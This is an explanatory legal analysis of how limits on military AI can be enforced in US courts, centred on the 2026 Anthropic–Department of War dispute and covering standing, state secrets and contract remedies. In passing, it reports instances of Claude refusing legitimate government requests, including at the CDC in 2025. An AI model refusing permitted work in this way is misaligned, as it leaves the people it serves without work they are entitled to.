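# Enforcing limits on military AI in court: judicial deference, bid protests, injunctions and timing

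## The limits, the dispute of 2026 and the courts involved

The United States armed forces buy much of their most capable artificial intelligence from private companies. Contract terms, acts of Congress, the Constitution and the Defense Department's own directives restrict how they may use it. Most of the public argument is about mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. A limit on either has little effect unless someone can enforce it against the department, and in the United States that usually means going to court.

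The dispute of 2026 began when Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, refused to drop two restrictions on military use. The Defense Department, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, then excluded the company from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued in two courts at once. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for the company in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, as Morse (2026) recounts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

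### Four sources of a limit

A use restriction is a term in a contract, licence or usage policy that forbids certain uses of an AI model. The developer drafts it and the customer agrees to it. Anthropic's general usage policy forbids, among other uses, designing weapons and surveilling people without their consent. The company has loosened the policy considerably for the government. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) mentions a government addendum that permits analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. According to the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the version for defence work also permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two bans throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

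A developer can rewrite its policy for new customers at any time, but changing a signed agreement normally takes both sides. The government, however, has unusual powers to end a contract for its own convenience and to direct changes, as the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Such agreements also bind only the parties who signed them, so the restriction no longer applies if the department moves to a competitor.

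A statutory limit is a restriction on government use of AI that Congress has enacted. Only Congress can amend or repeal it, and it applies no matter whose model an agency uses. But in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen finds significant gaps in existing law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, some of them open to competing readings. General surveillance statutes, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, do apply when an agency uses AI. Anthropic wanted a contractual ban in addition to these statutes because, it argues, Congress enacted them before anyone could collect and analyse data about Americans at the speed and scale that AI allows.

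The Constitution binds the department whether or not a contract mentions it. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, is the provision most relevant to AI surveillance. Amending the Constitution in practice requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so its meaning changes mostly when judges reinterpret it. In the Anthropic dispute, the company invoked the First Amendment against punishment for its speech and the Fifth against sanctions without fair procedure. Those claims concern how the government treats a supplier rather than how it uses the model.

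The department's internal policy also sets limits. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before deployment. Rosen stresses that this is not statute, and that updating such directives is usually a long process poorly suited to fast-moving technology. Relaxing existing rules could be much faster than writing new ones, though. In the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of January 9, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and told officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. Hegseth did not name Directive 3000.09, but it is a non-statutory requirement, so the department could presumably waive parts of it without outside approval.

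### The dispute up to the lawsuits

Claude was already well established in the department when the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The two bans were in force when the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's as an other transaction agreement, a defence contract outside the ordinary federal procurement rules that is often used for prototypes. According to Rosen, the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the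 award.

That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage policy and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits (the parties also write "all lawful uses"). Anthropic conceded most points but refused to drop the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

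On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the department's negotiating position a general rule. His memorandum gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wanted "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Most of the document is about speed. Hegseth asked for monthly reports on deployment speed and for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An "any lawful use" clause removes the developer's own limits but keeps those set by statutes and the Constitution. The department is the first to interpret these remaining limits and, Tillipman warns, often the only one to do so at the moment of use.

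The department had a serious argument. Elected officials and the people they appoint, not software vendors, answer for how the country fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected to terms that would restrict the department more than the law does. He later declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. A commander would understandably not want to make that call during an operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one military operation.

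Anthropic answered that it claimed no say over operations. It publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and argued only that it knew the limits of its own product. Before the break, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use the executive had asked about. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions other than through its usage policies.

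Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

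At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced, also on social media, that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with it. In the same post he required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

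The department issued two supply chain risk designations in papers dated March 3, one under its own supply chain statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it allows the government to exclude that product from procurement. To Anthropic's knowledge, no American company had ever received one. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received both designation letters that evening.

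Anthropic filed its two suits on March 9. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the company challenged the section 3252 designation and both February 27 directives in California. It challenged the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit because FASCSA allows review only there.

Neither suit in the best-known litigation over limits on military AI asked a judge to enforce the two bans. Anthropic wanted protection from punishment for insisting on the bans. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) to the D.C. Circuit states at the start that the case is not about forcing the department to do business with the company, and concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Even a complete victory would leave the department free to buy a rival's model without such bans.

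### A limit on paper

If the department had broken one of the bans while they were still in force, Anthropic could have done very little about it by itself. The Northern District of California found that the restriction on defence use was "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technically, and that the company had no direct view of how the department used Claude. Once a model is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the recording cannot block a request. Anthropic supplied this evidence, though the government did not rebut it.

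The D.C. Circuit majority instead emphasised that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these have more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two accounts are partly compatible. Training gives a model general tendencies to refuse some requests, while the usage policy is a promise by the customer. A model may refuse legitimate work, as happened in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It may also comply with a request that breaks the contract, since nothing in the California record suggests that the software checks requests against the contract's terms. The government's worry about unpredictable refusals therefore has some basis, but those refusals did not give Anthropic a way to enforce its two bans.

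A developer that cannot see a forbidden use will learn of it late, perhaps from a newspaper, or never, so it can hardly ask a judge to stop that use beforehand.

### Where a challenge can go

Federal district courts are the general federal trial courts. They hear claims that an agency has violated a statute or the Constitution. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, lifts the government's immunity from these suits when the plaintiff seeks something other than money. A district judge can take evidence and issue a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids or requires conduct until the court decides the case. In the final judgment, the judge can set aside the agency's decision. Claims that are in substance for breach of a government contract mostly have to be brought in other forums.

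The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) ordinarily reviews the rulings of the district court in Washington and the decisions of many federal agencies. It is the only court where a supplier can challenge an exclusion under FASCSA. The supplier has 60 days from notification to file a petition. Three judges decide the case from the agency's record and the lawyers' arguments, without a trial. They can grant a stay, which suspends the agency's decision during the review.

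The Court of Federal Claims hears claims for money against the United States, including disputes over federal contracts. It is a poor fit for a developer that thinks the department has breached a use restriction. Tillipman explains that under the ordinary procurement rules, a contractor typically has to keep performing during the dispute, and the remedy is usually money. The court also hears bid protests, in which a bidder or would-be bidder challenges how the government tenders or awards a contract, and it can issue injunctions in those cases.

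The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, decides bid protests as a quicker and cheaper alternative to litigation. It is not a court and can only recommend remedies, though agencies usually comply. A protest there concerns the legality of a procurement, so a company might conceivably use one to challenge an "any lawful use" clause in a tender, but not to complain about what soldiers do with the model afterwards.

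An analyst can run a surveillance query in seconds, while each of Anthropic's two suits took more than five months to reach a ruling on the merits. American forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the president's order to stop using it, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Removal gets harder as more work depends on a model. Deployment lock-in is the point at which removing or restricting a deployed AI system has become too costly or disruptive to order. Can any of these four bodies act before that point, or before the forbidden use has happened?

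## Who can sue over a limit on military AI

None of these bodies can act until someone brings a case it has the power to hear. Anthropic could do this fairly easily because the government announced its sanctions publicly and sent the company two letters. When an analyst runs a person's data through an AI model, the government notifies neither that person nor the model's developer. Either would need a legal right to sue, an injury of their own, a question that judges are willing to answer, and evidence. Many suits over secret programmes fail on one of these points before a judge considers whether the government broke the law.

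### A right to sue

Congress can forbid something without letting anyone sue over it. Some surveillance laws do let people claim damages from the United States, including for wilful violations of parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts how agencies get customers' data from communications companies. Where a law provides no remedy, judges once inferred a right to sue fairly freely, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court has required evidence that Congress meant to create one. The Court has also nearly closed off damages claims based directly on the Constitution, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it treated national security as a reason not to allow new ones.

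That leaves the Administrative Procedure Act as the main route. A plaintiff can use it even if the statute the agency broke does not provide for lawsuits. But the plaintiff's interests must arguably be among those the statute protects, and the suit must challenge a specific, final decision rather than a general pattern of conduct. A signed order to start an AI programme would probably qualify, but a single query by an analyst probably would not. Courts also do not review decisions where Congress has ruled this out or left the matter wholly to the agency's discretion.

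The Act does not reach "military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory". In *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991) the D.C. Circuit read this exception fairly narrowly, as covering commands in combat zones and in the preparation for or aftermath of battle. It agreed to review a rule that let the department give troops unapproved drugs during the Gulf War without their consent. On the court's reading, the exception covers a commander's targeting order in Iran but not a decision in Washington to run a model on Americans' data. It is less clear whether it covers a targeting system that headquarters approves and troops then use abroad.

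A plaintiff who cannot sue under the Act can still ask a judge to stop an official who is acting entirely outside the law. The Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. The official must have violated a specific statutory prohibition, and the plaintiff must have no other adequate way to get review. If Congress had enacted a clear ban on a particular use of AI, violating it could meet that test.

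### The statutes in force in December 2026

There is very little legislation on military AI to enforce. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The existing provisions are mostly in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, many meant to speed up adoption. The act for 2027 was still a bill on December 8, 2026, the date of the U.S. House of Representatives' text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

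The table below lists the main provisions in force. The descriptions come largely from two more Congressional Research Service briefings, the *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons and *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). None of the defence act provisions gives private people an express right to sue.

| Provision | What it requires | Who might get into court |
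|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, section 1532 | The department may not buy or use AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; the secretary can grant waivers | A rival bidder or an excluded supplier, over a particular purchase |
| 2024 act, section 251 | Notice to the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 | Probably nobody outside Congress |
| 2025 act, section 1066 | Yearly report to the committees, through 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed | Probably nobody outside Congress |
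| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice to the committees within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09 | Probably nobody outside Congress |
| 2025 act, section 1638 | States a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use | Nobody |
| 2026 act, sections 1512, 1513, 1533 and 6603 | Security rules, procurement requirements and testing standards for AI in the department and the intelligence agencies | In theory someone harmed by a missed deadline |
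| FISA and the Stored Communications Act | Limits on electronic surveillance and on demands for customer data, with or without AI | A person under surveillance, who can prove it |

Only section 1532 forbids the department to use an AI system, and the ban depends on who built the system. For example, soldiers may use an American model for tasks where DeepSeek's is banned. The secretary can make case-by-case exceptions for research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism.

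The reporting laws have more to do with autonomous weapons, but they only require paperwork. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires each notice of a waiver to give the reason, the weapon or technology concerned and the expected duration, in unclassified form with a classified annex if necessary. If the department never sent the notice, a citizen could not easily sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information withheld from them, but the law in that case entitled the public to the information, whereas Section 1061 entitles only the congressional committees to it. Basumallik and colleagues also identify a gap in the duty, since the department need not tell the committees when a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

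In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the U.S. Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. The provision is headed "Sense of Congress", and its operative text states a policy without ordering any official to act, so there would be no duty for a judge to enforce.

Section 1533 requires a team of officials to finish a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department to assess its major systems by January 2028. Congress set no performance standard for the models, and "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that judges can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, so someone could in principle sue over a missed deadline. But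 it is hard to think of anyone outside the department whom the delay would injure. The same act required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material showed by the end of June whether it had done so, and the act did not require the department to announce it.

### Why an internal directive does not fill the gap

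Directive 3000.09 is more substantive than any of these statutes. Under the January 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

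Outsiders normally cannot enforce a directive like this, although courts sometimes hold agencies to their own rules. That principle goes back to *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), in which immigration officials had bypassed their own procedure for deciding whether to let a man stay in the country. It helps people whose rights a rule is meant to protect, such as a soldier whom the army discharges without following its regulations, but rarely an outsider who objects that officials skipped a step in an internal review. A judge would also struggle to decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the government called the word flexible and said that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

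The executive can replace such rules as well as waive them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that on June 5, 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It refers to constitutional rights and privacy law, but the privacy group EPIC dismissed this as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism is legally fair in one respect, because a presidential memorandum that mentions those rights gives nobody a new claim.

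The department's rules on surveillance have the same weakness. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, filed the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) with a supporting brief in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case. The motion describes a 2016 manual that lets defence intelligence staff intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function needs it. The department treats information as publicly available if anyone can buy it. The groups are advocates, but the case law supports their view that such policies are "largely unenforceable".

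### An injury of one's own

To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can redress, and disagreeing with the government does not count as an injury. In surveillance cases, the usual obstacle is that the people affected do not know it.

The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They said their work put them in regular contact with likely targets. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the injury they feared was too speculative to give them standing. A threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on guessing that the government would choose their contacts, use section 702 rather than another power,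 get the special surveillance court's approval, succeed in the interception and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages. Some of them had begun flying abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

The government had a good reason to resist. As the Court pointed out, if plaintiffs could get standing by making officials confirm or deny surveillance, even privately to the judge, a terrorist could sue to find out whether they were under surveillance. The Court also said that someone would be able to challenge the law, because prosecutors had to notify defendants when they used evidence from section 702, but it later emerged that prosecutors had not been giving that notice.

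AI analysis of bulk data changes this reasoning somewhat. According to the ACLU and CDT, Section 702 surveillance has nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. Defence agencies also buy large commercial datasets that mix foreigners with Americans. If a model processes a whole dataset, plaintiffs don't have to guess which records analysts will choose. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted a version of this argument in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a case about the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records. It held that collection was itself an injury, and that the agency's computers searched everyone's records on each query even if no human looked at them. The ACLU also won on the merits, because the statute had never authorised collection on that scale.

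But the ACLU could prove that the agency had its records only because Edward Snowden had leaked a court order to its phone company and officials had then acknowledged the programme. The Supreme Court has since become stricter about what counts as a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists, but the Court held that those whose files the company had never sent to anyone could not sue for damages. The government would no doubt compare those files to an AI-generated profile that no official has opened. The plaintiff would reply that government intrusion into private life, unlike a mistake in a company's database, is a harm in its own right. The plaintiff's argument seems better, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

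Being afraid to speak is not enough to give someone the right to sue either. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), civilians challenged the Army's monitoring of political protest in the United States, which included a computer data bank. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they had shown no more than a "chilling" effect. In October 2025, three unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in New York over the monitoring of noncitizens' social media, which they said relied on AI. To avoid the same outcome, the unions alleged specific losses, saying that members had deleted posts and withdrawn from public union activity. The defendants are civilian agencies, but a challenge to AI surveillance by the military would need similar evidence.

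### Questions that judges decline to answer

Courts decline to decide "political questions", which are disputes that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president or that judges have no workable standard for deciding. Disputes over military strikes are the usual example. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Clinton had linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. The owners denied both links and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010) the full D.C. Circuit refused to decide who was right, because a ruling would have meant reassessing the president's reasons for the attack. The court distinguished questions about whether military action was wise from purely legal ones, such as whether the government had the authority to act.

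A panel of the same court applied that decision in *Jaber v. United States* (2017). A drone strike in Yemen had killed two men, including an imam who preached against al-Qaeda. Their family sued under statutes and asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. The panel still dismissed the case because it would have had to judge whether the strike was a justified mistake. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this but wrote separately that no other institution was providing real oversight.

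A plaintiff suing under a statutory limit on military AI would be in a stronger position than the family business in *El-Shifa* or the bereaved relatives in *Jaber*. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide what a statute means and whether it is valid, even on a subject as sensitive as the status of Jerusalem. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, had argued in *El-Shifa* that the Supreme Court had never used the political question doctrine to avoid a claim that the executive had broken a statute. If Congress required a human to approve each target, a judge could ask whether anyone had done so without asking whether the target was a good one. The government would cite *Jaber* and answer that nobody can examine the approval of a strike without examining the strike. Much would depend on the statute's wording. If it required "appropriate human judgment",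 a judge would have to make the kind of inquiry that *El-Shifa* forbids. A requirement to record a human decision would mostly avoid that problem.

The doctrine is much less of an obstacle to suits over surveillance of Americans inside the United States. Courts have ruled on searches by federal officials since the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

### Proof

Even a plaintiff who gets this far may not be allowed to use the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of a department can ask a judge to exclude information if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The case then continues without that information if possible. Judges dismiss the case if the plaintiff cannot prove the claim any other way, or if the government would need the secret to defend itself.

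Two Supreme Court decisions in March 2022 strengthened the government's state secrets privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in southern California had sued over an informant's secret recordings in their mosques. They argued that FISA, under which judges examine surveillance evidence in private, had replaced the privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed, but left open when the privilege justifies dismissing a whole case. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo detainee sought evidence from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the prison, but the Court upheld the privilege because confirmation by insiders would give foreign governments information that press reports could not.

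*Zubaydah* matters for commercial AI because a developer's cleared engineers are insiders in much the same sense. News reports that the military used Claude in a particular operation would not stop the department from blocking the engineers' testimony about that operation or withholding the prompts and logs.

ACLU and CDT complain that the government uses both defences in turn, first arguing that plaintiffs cannot show they were under surveillance and then, if they can, invoking the privilege. The ACLU represented the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in one such case, a 2015 suit against the National Security Agency over the interception of internet traffic. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, an appeals court in Virginia, found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing for the case to continue, but dismissed it because the agency's defence would have exposed secrets.

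Two routes partly avoid these problems. One is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request agency records and sue if the agency refuses. The refusal itself counts as the injury needed to sue. The ACLU brought such a case in April 2024 for documents about the National Security Agency's use of AI. The unclassified notices under section 1061 would be an obvious request. However, agencies may withhold properly classified material, and a requester who wins gets documents, not an order to stop the activity.

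The other route is a criminal trial. Agron Hasbajrami, whom the FBI arrested in 2011, learned only after pleading guilty that section 702 had played a part in his case. In a ruling that became public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching without a warrant for Hasbajrami's communications in data it already held. The ruling could help people challenge AI analysis of stored data, because the judge treated the search as a separate event from the collection. But the judge did not exclude the evidence, and the ruling came more than thirteen years after the arrest. Defendants also need to be told about the surveillance before they can challenge it, and agencies sometimes rebuild a trail of evidence from other sources to keep the original surveillance out of court, a practice known as parallel construction.

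### One breach and six possible plaintiffs

Suppose Congress forbids the department to use AI to build profiles of Americans from bulk data or to let AI attack people without a human decision. The statute has no section on lawsuits. Officials do both in a classified programme that runs on a commercial model.

| Plaintiff | Best claim | Main obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The department put its model to an illegal use | It may never find out, and needs an injury beyond disapproval | Poor under the statute alone |
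| Person surveilled | Administrative Procedure Act or Fourth Amendment | Proving surveillance, then state secrets | Poor while the programme is secret, fair after official disclosure |
| Service member | An order to take part was illegal | Courts' reluctance to interfere in the chain of command | Poor, unless the order or a punishment causes personal harm |
| Foreign victim | Unlawful killing or injury | Political questions and immunity for combat | Very poor |
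| State | Harm to its own data, staff or powers | It cannot sue the federal government just to protect its residents | Poor |
| Member of Congress | Officials ignored an act of Congress | The injury belongs to Congress as a whole | Very poor |

Foreign victims have the weakest case, even though their injuries are the most serious. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with the computerised Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, did not treat the case as a political question. But it dismissed the claims against the government, which keeps its immunity for combat activities in time of war, declared or not, and also dismissed those against the contractors.

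The main obstacle for members of Congress is *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that individual legislators usually cannot sue over a general loss of legislative power. The D.C. Circuit applied that rule to members who challenged the bombing of Yugoslavia. A whole chamber, or a committee it authorises, would have a better claim than individual members to a report the department withheld. A state would need an injury like the loss of control over its own National Guard, which states alleged in the 2025 suits over domestic troop deployments.

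Service members' chances vary more than the table shows. In 2016 an Army captain who believed that the war against Islamic State was illegal lost in the district court, partly because disagreeing with one's orders is not an injury. But in 2004 a judge in Washington halted compulsory anthrax vaccination because it broke a federal law that requires troops' consent before the department gives them unapproved drugs, unless the president waives the requirement. Those plaintiffs were defending their own bodies under a statute Congress wrote to protect them. An operator whom the department orders to run an illegal AI system has no such direct interest. The operator could refuse the order and argue at a court-martial that it was unlawful, but would risk prison if the military judge disagreed.

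The developer's standing problem is easier to fix. Under the imagined statute alone, Anthropic or a competitor would have to explain how the department's illegal use of its product injures it, and claiming damage to its reputation from a programme nobody knows about would not be convincing. If the ban is also a term of the developer's contract, a violation breaks the department's promise to the company.

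## Enforcing a use restriction as a contract or licence term

A developer can sue when the government breaks a contract with it, without proving that anyone spied on the developer, which removes most of its standing problem. But the main remedy American law provides for such a breach is money, so a developer that wants a judge to stop a forbidden use has very few options.

### A claim under an ordinary contract

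Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook, and disputes over them follow the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. Suppose a developer with such a contract learns that the department has used its model to profile Americans in bulk, which the contract forbids. Before suing, the developer must send a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, and certify the claim if it exceeds $100,000. The officer has 60 days to decide or, on a claim above that amount, to name a later date. If the officer denies the claim, the developer has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

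During a dispute, the developer normally has to keep the model running, because the standard disputes clause obliges a contractor to continue work. A serious enough breach by the government can release the contractor from that duty. But a developer that switched off its model on that basis, and then lost the argument, would be in default.

Damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. This works well for an unpaid invoice, but in this example the department has paid in full, and the developer has lost little that a judge can price, except perhaps some reputation. The real injury is to the Americans in the profiles, who are not parties to the contract.

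Besides money, the Act allows a contractor to ask for an interpretation of a contract term. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, confirmed that judges can rule on such a request. For instance, a developer could ask for a declaration that its ban covers data bought from brokers. The judge may decline if damages would be an adequate remedy. A declaration also does not order anyone to stop, though officials would find it awkward to continue the banned use openly after losing.

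The government can also end the contract under a standard clause that lets it terminate for its own convenience. It then pays for completed work and reasonable closing costs, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. Judges presume that officials act in good faith and rarely overturn a termination without proof of bad faith. This power is sensible because military needs change and taxpayers should not have to keep buying what the forces no longer want. But it means that a developer that insists on its restriction may lose the contract.

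### Other transaction agreements and integrators

The best-known AI agreements differ from ordinary contracts. The procurement database HigherGov lists OpenAI's June 2025 award, like Anthropic's, as an other transaction agreement for a prototype. Tillipman notes that, under the department's guide, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements. The parties may adopt the Act's procedures, write their own or include none.

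This could help a developer with enough bargaining power to negotiate a right to suspend service during a dispute. It could also leave the developer worse off, because the court's power to declare what a term means without awarding money depends on the Contract Disputes Act. If the agreement provides no remedy, the developer can probably only sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims. AI companies like such agreements anyway. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders from AI firms and found that they favour contracts that are flexible, negotiated and quick to award.

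The sums may also be smaller than the announcements imply. The department valued OpenAI's award at $200 million, but HigherGov lists its potential value as just under $2 million. A contract ceiling does not oblige the department to spend that amount, so a developer whose agreement ended early could not expect to recover the unspent part.

The military often gets a model through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' technology into its own product. Claude reached classified networks partly through the Maven Smart System made by Palantir, a data analysis company. The integrator has the contract with the government, and the developer has a commercial agreement with the integrator. A subcontractor generally cannot bring its own claim under the Contract Disputes Act and needs the main contractor to bring one for it. Palantir would have little reason to fight a major customer over a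 restriction that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could sue Palantir instead, but only if Palantir had promised to impose the restriction on its users or to take responsibility for their conduct.

| How the military gets the model | Who owes the developer the promise | Work during a dispute | What a court could probably give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement contract | The department | The developer must normally continue | Damages, perhaps a ruling on what a term means |
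| Other transaction agreement | The department | Depends on the agreement | Damages, unless the agreement provides more |
| Integrator's product | The integrator | Depends on the commercial agreement | Damages from the integrator, possibly an injunction against it |

### Why judges rarely order the government to keep a contract

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Tucker Act of 1887 gives that consent for money claims based on a contract, and sends all but the smallest to the Court of Federal Claims. Outside bid protests, that court has almost no power to issue injunctions. Federal district courts can issue them, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not lift the government's immunity where another statute implicitly forbids the remedy, and courts read the Tucker Act as forbidding orders to perform a contract. In *Sharp v. Weinberger* (1986), Antonin Scalia, then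 a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote that money is the only remedy when the federal government breaches a contract.

The Supreme Court applied this division in two emergency rulings on grants in 2025. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, it voted five to four to suspend a Boston judge's order that the Education Department restore teacher-training grants. It reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let a district judge "enforce a contractual obligation to pay money". In August, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Court split a dispute over some $783 million in medical research grants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's deciding vote sent the challenge to the cancelled grants towards the Court of Federal Claims but left the challenge to the agency's underlying guidance in the district court.

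A developer could point out that both cases were about payment, while it wants the department to stop doing something, but the older rule in *Sharp* would still be an obstacle. The *NIH* ruling may be more useful. If the department adopted a general policy of ignoring use restrictions, a district judge could perhaps review it, provided the developer could name a statute or constitutional provision that the policy violated.

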